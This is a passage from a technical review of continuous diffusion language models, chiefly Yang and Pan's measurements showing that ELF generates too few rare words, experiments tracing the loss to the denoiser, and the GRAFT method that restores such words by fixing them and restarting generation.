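Posterior Refinement and SemiCat's sampler both give uncertain tokens more chances to change, and they are compatible in principle. Posterior Refinement keeps confident tokens fixed, whereas SemiCat's sampler only makes them less likely to change. Fixing tokens permanently saves computation but prevents mistakes in them from being corrected. Agarwal and colleagues mention revising kept tokens as a possible extension.

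Token Time Continuous Diffusion denoises confident tokens early so that they can guide the uncertain ones, whereas Inverse-Confidence Sampling denoises uncertain tokens sooner so that they can guide the rest. In Inverse-Confidence Sampling, a token's share of the denoising shrinks as its confidence grows, which tends to even out the differences between positions. Token Time Continuous Diffusion keeps each token's rank fixed, so the tokens that are ahead early stay ahead until the end.

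Both could be right for different tasks. In a Sudoku puzzle, if the clues determine a cell, filling it in is safe and narrows down the others. In ordinary prose, the easiest tokens to predict are often commas and words like "the", which reveal little about the rest of the sentence. Settling a token with a probability of 0.9 removes only 0.15 bits of uncertainty, while settling one with a probability of 0.1 removes 3.3 bits. Deciding early on "Paris" would help with many later words, but it is also more likely to be a poor choice. *GRAFT* follows a similar logic when it commits to rare words.

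The published tests fit this explanation but do not establish it. The clear gain from putting confident tokens first comes from Sudoku, while the gains from putting uncertain ones first come from images and free text. Testing both orders with the same network on both puzzles and prose would show whether the task determines which order is better.

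## Measurements of generated text: the words that go missing

*GRAFT* commits to rare words because Yang and Pan found that continuous diffusion models generate too few of them. The shortfall can be seen only by counting words across many finished texts. At any single position, one token usually has nearly all of the final probability.

### Counting rare words

Yang and Pan generated 1,000 passages of 1,024 tokens with each of three ELF models and compared them with 1,000 documents from OpenWebText, ELF's training data. The table groups words by their frequency in general English, according to a standard word list. Non-words are strings not on the list. The figures are percentages of all words, and the last column is the largest model's share divided by the human share.

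| Frequency in English | ELF, 105 million parameters | ELF, 652 million parameters | Human text | Largest model / human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 per million words | 94.48 | 91.79 | 87.85 | 1.04 |
| 1 to 10 per million | 3.14 | 5.82 | 8.12 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 to 1 per million | 0.44 | 0.80 | 2.51 | 0.32 |
| Less than 0.1 per million | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Non-words | 1.67 | 1.35 | 0.66 | 2.05 |

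The largest model uses common words at almost the human rate, the rarest words at 0.30 times the human rate, and non-words at about twice the human rate. A sixfold increase in size came with more words in the 1-to-10 band but no more of the rarest. The two models ran with different sampler settings, so comparing the columns does not isolate the effect of size.

Many of the non-words are invented names. A version of ELF that summarises news wrote "New Barcelona president Neyll has resigned from the Spanish club". In its summaries, 3.5 percent of names appeared neither in the article nor in the word list, compared with 0.8 percent in summaries by people. When the count included every name that the article did not support, people had the higher rate (34 percent, compared with 26 percent for ELF), because human writers add facts they already know. A translation model had little trouble with rare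 words, which it can carry over from the source sentence.

Word counts show a bias across many choices, but they don't show which tokens are wrong or how many. For example, if a model writes "the dog slept" where a person would have written "the whippet slept", the model's sentence contains no error.

Changing ELF's sampler settings did not remove the bias. Across different numbers of steps, guidance strengths and final temperatures, rare words (those with a frequency below 10 per million) appeared at 0.33 to 0.65 times the human rate. Changing only how GPT-2 chose tokens, from always taking the most probable one to drawing at random, raised its rate of rare words from zero to 1.27 times the human rate. A masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters came close to the human rate when it filled its blanks in random order with randomly drawn tokens. Both models draw tokens while they are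 generating the text, whereas ELF does not choose tokens until the end.

### Tracing the loss to the denoiser

The rare words seem to disappear before the final decoding. To test whether the decoder turns them into common words, Yang and Pan encoded 128 of the human documents and gave the clean vectors to ELF's decoder, which recovered all but one of 124,212 tokens. ELF was trained on these documents, which may have helped, and generated vectors are less clean. But adding random noise as large as the denoiser's typical errors changed at most 0.3 percent of tokens in any frequency band.

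The next test compared ELF's denoising mode, which learns by squared error, with its decoding mode, which learns by cross-entropy. Yang and Pan added noise to 96 documents until the signal share was 0.5, gave both modes the same noisy vectors, and checked which word each mode's output represented. The smallest model's error rates were:

| Frequency in English | Denoising mode | Decoding mode |
|---|---|---|
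| At least 1,000 per million words | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 1 to 10 per million | 21.9% | 7.3% |
| Less than 0.1 per million | 16.1% | 5.5% |

The noisy vectors contained enough information to identify most of the rare words, but the denoising mode missed about three times as many of them as the decoding mode did.

This gap shows that the denoising mode handles rare words badly, but it can't by itself account for the shortfall. It opens after generated text has already lost its rare words. In ELF's own generation, the mix of common and rare words stops changing at a signal share of about 0.25. Even at a signal share of 0.31, the denoising mode was hardly worse than the other mode, and both missed most rare words.

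In a third test, Yang and Pan added noise to 200 documents, to a signal share of 0.31, and selected 4,036 positions where the original word was rare. At each position, they recorded the probability that the decoding mode gave to the strongest candidate other than the original, and checked whether the original word survived in the denoising mode's prediction. They grouped the positions into tenths, from the weakest competitors to the strongest. Rare words disappeared at 7 percent of positions in the first group, 78 percent in the fourth and 92 percent in the last. When a rare word disappeared, its strongest competitor replaced it 32 percent of the time.

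Yang and Pan attribute this to the denoiser's averaging, since a strong competitor pulls the average towards itself. But a denoiser that picked the most probable word would produce a similar curve, because a competitor with a probability of 0.7 leaves at most 0.3 for the original word. Another measurement rules out the simplest version of the averaging account, in which the predicted vector is a weighted average of the two words' embeddings and so lies on the line between them. The vector was off that line by 0.65 times the distance between the two embeddings, and the nearest point on the line would still have decoded to the rare word. The vector could still be an average over many candidates.

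LangFlow also generates too few rare words, though its shortfall is smaller. Its sampler averages embeddings too, but Chen and colleagues train it with cross-entropy, so the problem can occur without squared-error training.

The probability of the competitor, the strongest candidate other than the original token, predicted the loss of a known original with an AUROC of 0.84 for rare words and 0.88 across all the positions tested. A sampler could not use this signal, because identifying the competitor requires knowing the original token. The competitor is the second-ranked candidate if the original ranks first, and the top-ranked candidate otherwise.

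Yang and Pan also tested whether the size of the denoiser's errors matters. They replaced each error with a random error of the same length, and at least 99.9 percent of words stayed the same. The denoiser's own errors at a signal share of 0.25 changed 90 percent of the rarest words, and 96 percent of those changes produced a more common word. The distance to the right embedding is therefore not enough to tell whether a word stayed the same.

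### How the missing words hide

Midway through generation, ELF still spreads probability over many words at each position. Yang and Pan measure this as the number of effective candidates, the exponential of the entropy, which is 1 when one word is certain and 2 when two words are equally likely. When their method reads the decoder, the entropy is about 3.2 nats, or roughly 25 effective candidates. By the final readout, the average number of effective candidates is between 1.02 and 1.05, and the top word has a probability above 0.99 at 95 to 98 percent of positions.

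Suppose the decoder gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "whippet" 0.3 midway through generation. If the predicted vector then settles on "dog", its final probability might be 0.995, and it could be the same at a position where "whippet" was never a candidate. The large final margins that Du and Ma measured in ELF are consistent with this. Choosing the final word at random from the decoder's probabilities cannot bring the alternative back. When Yang and Pan switched from choosing the most probable word to random sampling and raised the temperature to 2, the share of rare words rose only from 4.70 to 4.83 percent.

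Invented names like "Neyll" might be easier to catch, but it is still unknown whether the final margin would flag them. Yang and Pan withdrew an early analysis in which the gap between the top two probabilities was 2.8 times smaller for non-words than elsewhere. They had found two bugs, one of which had mixed padding from after the end of the text into the data.

The usual measures of text quality also fail to detect the problem. The next table shows results for the smallest ELF model with different numbers of denoising steps. Repetition is the percentage of four-word sequences that have already appeared in the same passage.

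| Steps | Perplexity | Repetition | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 44.5 | 0.63% | 7.05% |
| 32 | 24.2 | 2.84% | 3.75% |
| 64 | 19.0 | 7.61% | 4.57% |
| Human text | not given | not given | 11.49% |

Perplexity improves from 44.5 to 19.0 while repetition rises twelvefold. The 64-step run also used less fresh noise, but the same pattern appears between 16 and 32 steps, where only the number of steps changed. GPT-2 assigns high probability to repeated phrases, so repetition lowers perplexity, as does avoiding rare words. In the 16-step run, 59 percent of the rare words come from passages with an unusual number of non-words, so that run is not a real exception to the shortage of rare words.

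*A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same flaw in perplexity and traced ELF's repetition to self-conditioning, which feeds each prediction into the next step. Strengthening this feedback increased repetition, and a model trained without it repeated almost nothing. The paper's remedy compares the feedback in repetitive and less repetitive passages, then subtracts the difference at every step. This reduced the average repetition of the smallest ELF model from 7.28 to 4.48 percent, but perplexity got worse. The missing rare words appear to be a separate problem, because changing the strength of self-conditioning left the share of rare words almost the same.

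Ratings of whole passages can hide faults too. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score text from ELF and three other diffusion models on a scale from 1 to 5. ELF had the highest score for fluency, 3.43, and the lowest for avoiding repetition, 2.40, but the four models' overall scores ranged only from 1.91 to 1.97.

Word entropy, the usual check on variety, looked normal in ELF's output. Words that occur less than once per million make up only 3.4 percent of human text, so losing two thirds of them barely affects a measure dominated by common words. The slope of word frequency against rank, on logarithmic scales, is more sensitive. It was −0.99 for the human text and −1.23 for the smallest ELF model, whose output is more concentrated in its most frequent words.

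### Restoring rare words midway

The remedy in *GRAFT* reads the decoder while the alternatives still exist. It needs no retraining and works as follows on ELF:

1. The program starts from noise and stops at a signal share of 0.2.
2. It runs the decoder and looks for positions where a rare word has a probability above 0.08 but is not the top choice.
3. It fixes up to eight of these words, starting with the most probable.
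4. It restarts from the same noise, with the fixed words in place from the first step.

After four such rounds, the program runs once more to the end. A passage of 1,024 tokens can therefore contain up to 32 fixed words. In the earlier example, "whippet" would qualify with its probability of 0.3, and the program would generate the rest of the sentence with that word in place.

The restart is necessary. When Yang and Pan nudged vectors towards rare words partway through generation and let it continue, later steps undid small nudges, while strong ones produced many more non-words. Only words in place from the start persisted reliably without damaging the text.

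When the program fixes a rare word, that word may replace the first piece of a longer word and merge with the leftover piece. Without safeguards, this raised the share of non-words from 2.35 to 4.14 percent. The program therefore swaps only single-token words and makes the next token start a new word. It also rejects words that never occur in a separate sample of 30,000 human documents and, on ELF, words that are mainly foreign. Fixed words also increase repetition, so the program applies the correction of Zhang and colleagues.

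The next table gives the results for 200 passages per run. "Rare words" is the model's share of rare words divided by the human share. The counting rules differ slightly from those in the first table, and 1.14 percent of the words in human text count as non-words under these rules.

| Model | Rare words, before | Rare words, after | Non-words, before | Non-words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF, 105 million | 0.42 | 0.82 | 2.64% | 2.57% |
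| ELF, 342 million | 0.48 | 1.01 | 1.97% | 3.11% |
| ELF, 652 million | 0.64 | 1.10 | 2.67% | 2.88% |
| LangFlow, 652 million | 0.77 | 1.03 | 3.28% | 3.79% |

LangFlow needed fewer fixed words, because the setting used for ELF raised it to 1.25 times the human rate. Yang and Pan chose the lower number on one run and confirmed it on two others. They treated only these two model families, both small by current standards, so it is not known whether larger continuous models have the same shortage.

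A control experiment shows that the choice of word matters. When the program fixed the decoder's top choice instead of the rare word, the smallest ELF model's share of rare words rose only from 5.01 to 5.31 percent, which could be chance. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain either. Picking the best of four ordinary passages, favoring those with more rare words, reached only 0.50 times the human rate. Yang and Pan also tested LangFlow with Rekesh and colleagues' inverse-confidence sampler, which never selects a word, and the share of rare words didn't change.

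The fixed words seem to suit their contexts. GPT-2 Large scored 53 percent of those in ELF's text above the median for rare words in human writing; an exact match with human writing would give 50 percent. The scores could have been inflated because the rest of the text had formed around these words, but the figure was 57 percent when GPT-2 scored them in the drafts from which the program had picked them. A word that is losing midway through generation is therefore not necessarily a poor choice. But the program selects words that are plausible under the model, whether or not they are true, and its output still contained invented names such as "Edgelen". A test on news summaries could not show whether the method affects such inventions, because the usual settings fixed only one word across 200 summaries.

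The method takes two to three and a half times as much computation as an ordinary run. In a nearly identical configuration on the smallest ELF model, perplexity rose from 26.5 to 46.8, even after passages with too much repetition or too many non-words were removed. Most of the increase came from the repetition correction, and some of it reflects the higher probability GPT-2 gives to common words. MAUVE, which compares the distribution of generated text with that of human text, also fell, from 0.851 to 0.777 on the smallest ELF model and from 0.927 to 0.803 on LangFlow. This drop is harder to dismiss. Yang and Pan did not run a large comparison with human readers, so they have shown that the method makes word frequencies more human-like, but not that it makes the writing better.

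### Why CoDAR blames rounding

*CoDAR* attributes the weakness of continuous models mainly to rounding, because a linear classifier recovered less than a third of the tokens in its test. ELF's decoder recovered practically all of the tokens in its own test. The two tests used different vectors and decoders, so both results can be right.

The length of the vectors does not explain the difference in recovery. CoDAR uses 768 numbers per vector, compared with ELF's 512, and its decoder reads the whole passage, but it still missed 8.5 percent of tokens. ELF's T5 vectors may be easier to match to their tokens.

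ELF's decoder also uses context, the main feature that *CoDAR* recommends, although it chooses all tokens at once instead of from left to right. ELF's near-perfect recovery is therefore consistent with the claim that a weak decoder does harm, but it shows that a strong decoder is not enough to produce a human-like mix of words.

A simpler decoder could lose rare words in addition to any that the denoiser has already replaced. The linear readout that Du and Ma trained disagrees with ELF's decoder disproportionately often on rare tokens and numbers. Correcting those disagreements restores words that ELF's decoder can still recover from the vectors, but not words that the denoiser has replaced.

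The two models also leave different amounts of choice to the decoder. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 almost triples the diversity of CoDAR's text, whereas raising it to 2 barely changes ELF's share of rare words. CoDAR's final vectors evidently leave several words possible, and its decoder can draw one of them. Yang and Pan say ELF lacks this kind of choice, so CoDAR's design might preserve more rare words. Counting the rare words in CoDAR's output would test this directly, but its published results cover only perplexity and diversity.
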